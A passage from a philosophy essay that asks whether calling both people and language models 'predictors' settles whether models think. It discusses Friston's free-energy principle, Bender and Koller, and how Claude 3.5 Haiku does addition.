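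This is a fair objection to premise 2 if the premise means that people are nothing but predictors. But the argument only needs prediction to be one true description of people among others. The same holds for language models. After post-training, prediction is not a chatbot's only purpose, because its designers also want it to be helpful or correct.

Another reply is that people act on the world and learn from what happens. A child who wonders whether a pot is hot can touch it. A language model can't, and its predictions during pretraining have no effect on the text it gets next. This difference matters for Bender and Koller's question of how words get their meaning. It is less clear-cut for models that use tools, since they can run a program and get the result, although their weights usually stay the same afterwards. But it is a difference in data and training, since a system could learn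 from touching pots and still do nothing except count how often each kind was hot.

The parity argument also becomes weaker as its central term becomes looser. Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, has proposed the free-energy principle, which holds that living things act to minimise surprise, in the technical sense that they stay in the kinds of states that are normal for them. Its supporters can answer the dark room problem by saying that people expect food, company and variety, so a dark room would surprise them. Critics reply that if expectations can include whatever people turn out to seek, the principle fits any behaviour. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, makes the related complaint that terms such as "prediction error" are spreading while the commitments of the wider family of theories often stay implicit.

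If "predictor" describes everything that brains do and everything that language models do, it can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. Calling a language model a predictor therefore doesn't by itself rule out that it thinks, and it doesn't support the claim that it thinks either. People and stones are both made of atoms, which shows that things made of atoms can think, but not that stones do.

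Alexander mostly draws the modest conclusion and allows that some differences between the algorithms of people and AIs may be important. But Alexander goes further in saying that, in both, the level above the strange geometry looks like "good, normal thinking", such as carrying the one. Addition is one of the few tasks where researchers have looked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough total with the last digit instead of carrying the one. Some people may also do this when they add in their heads, while others carry the one as they would on paper. If the theory of predictive coding is right, both kinds of people are predictors, so calling them that doesn't show which of them add like Claude.
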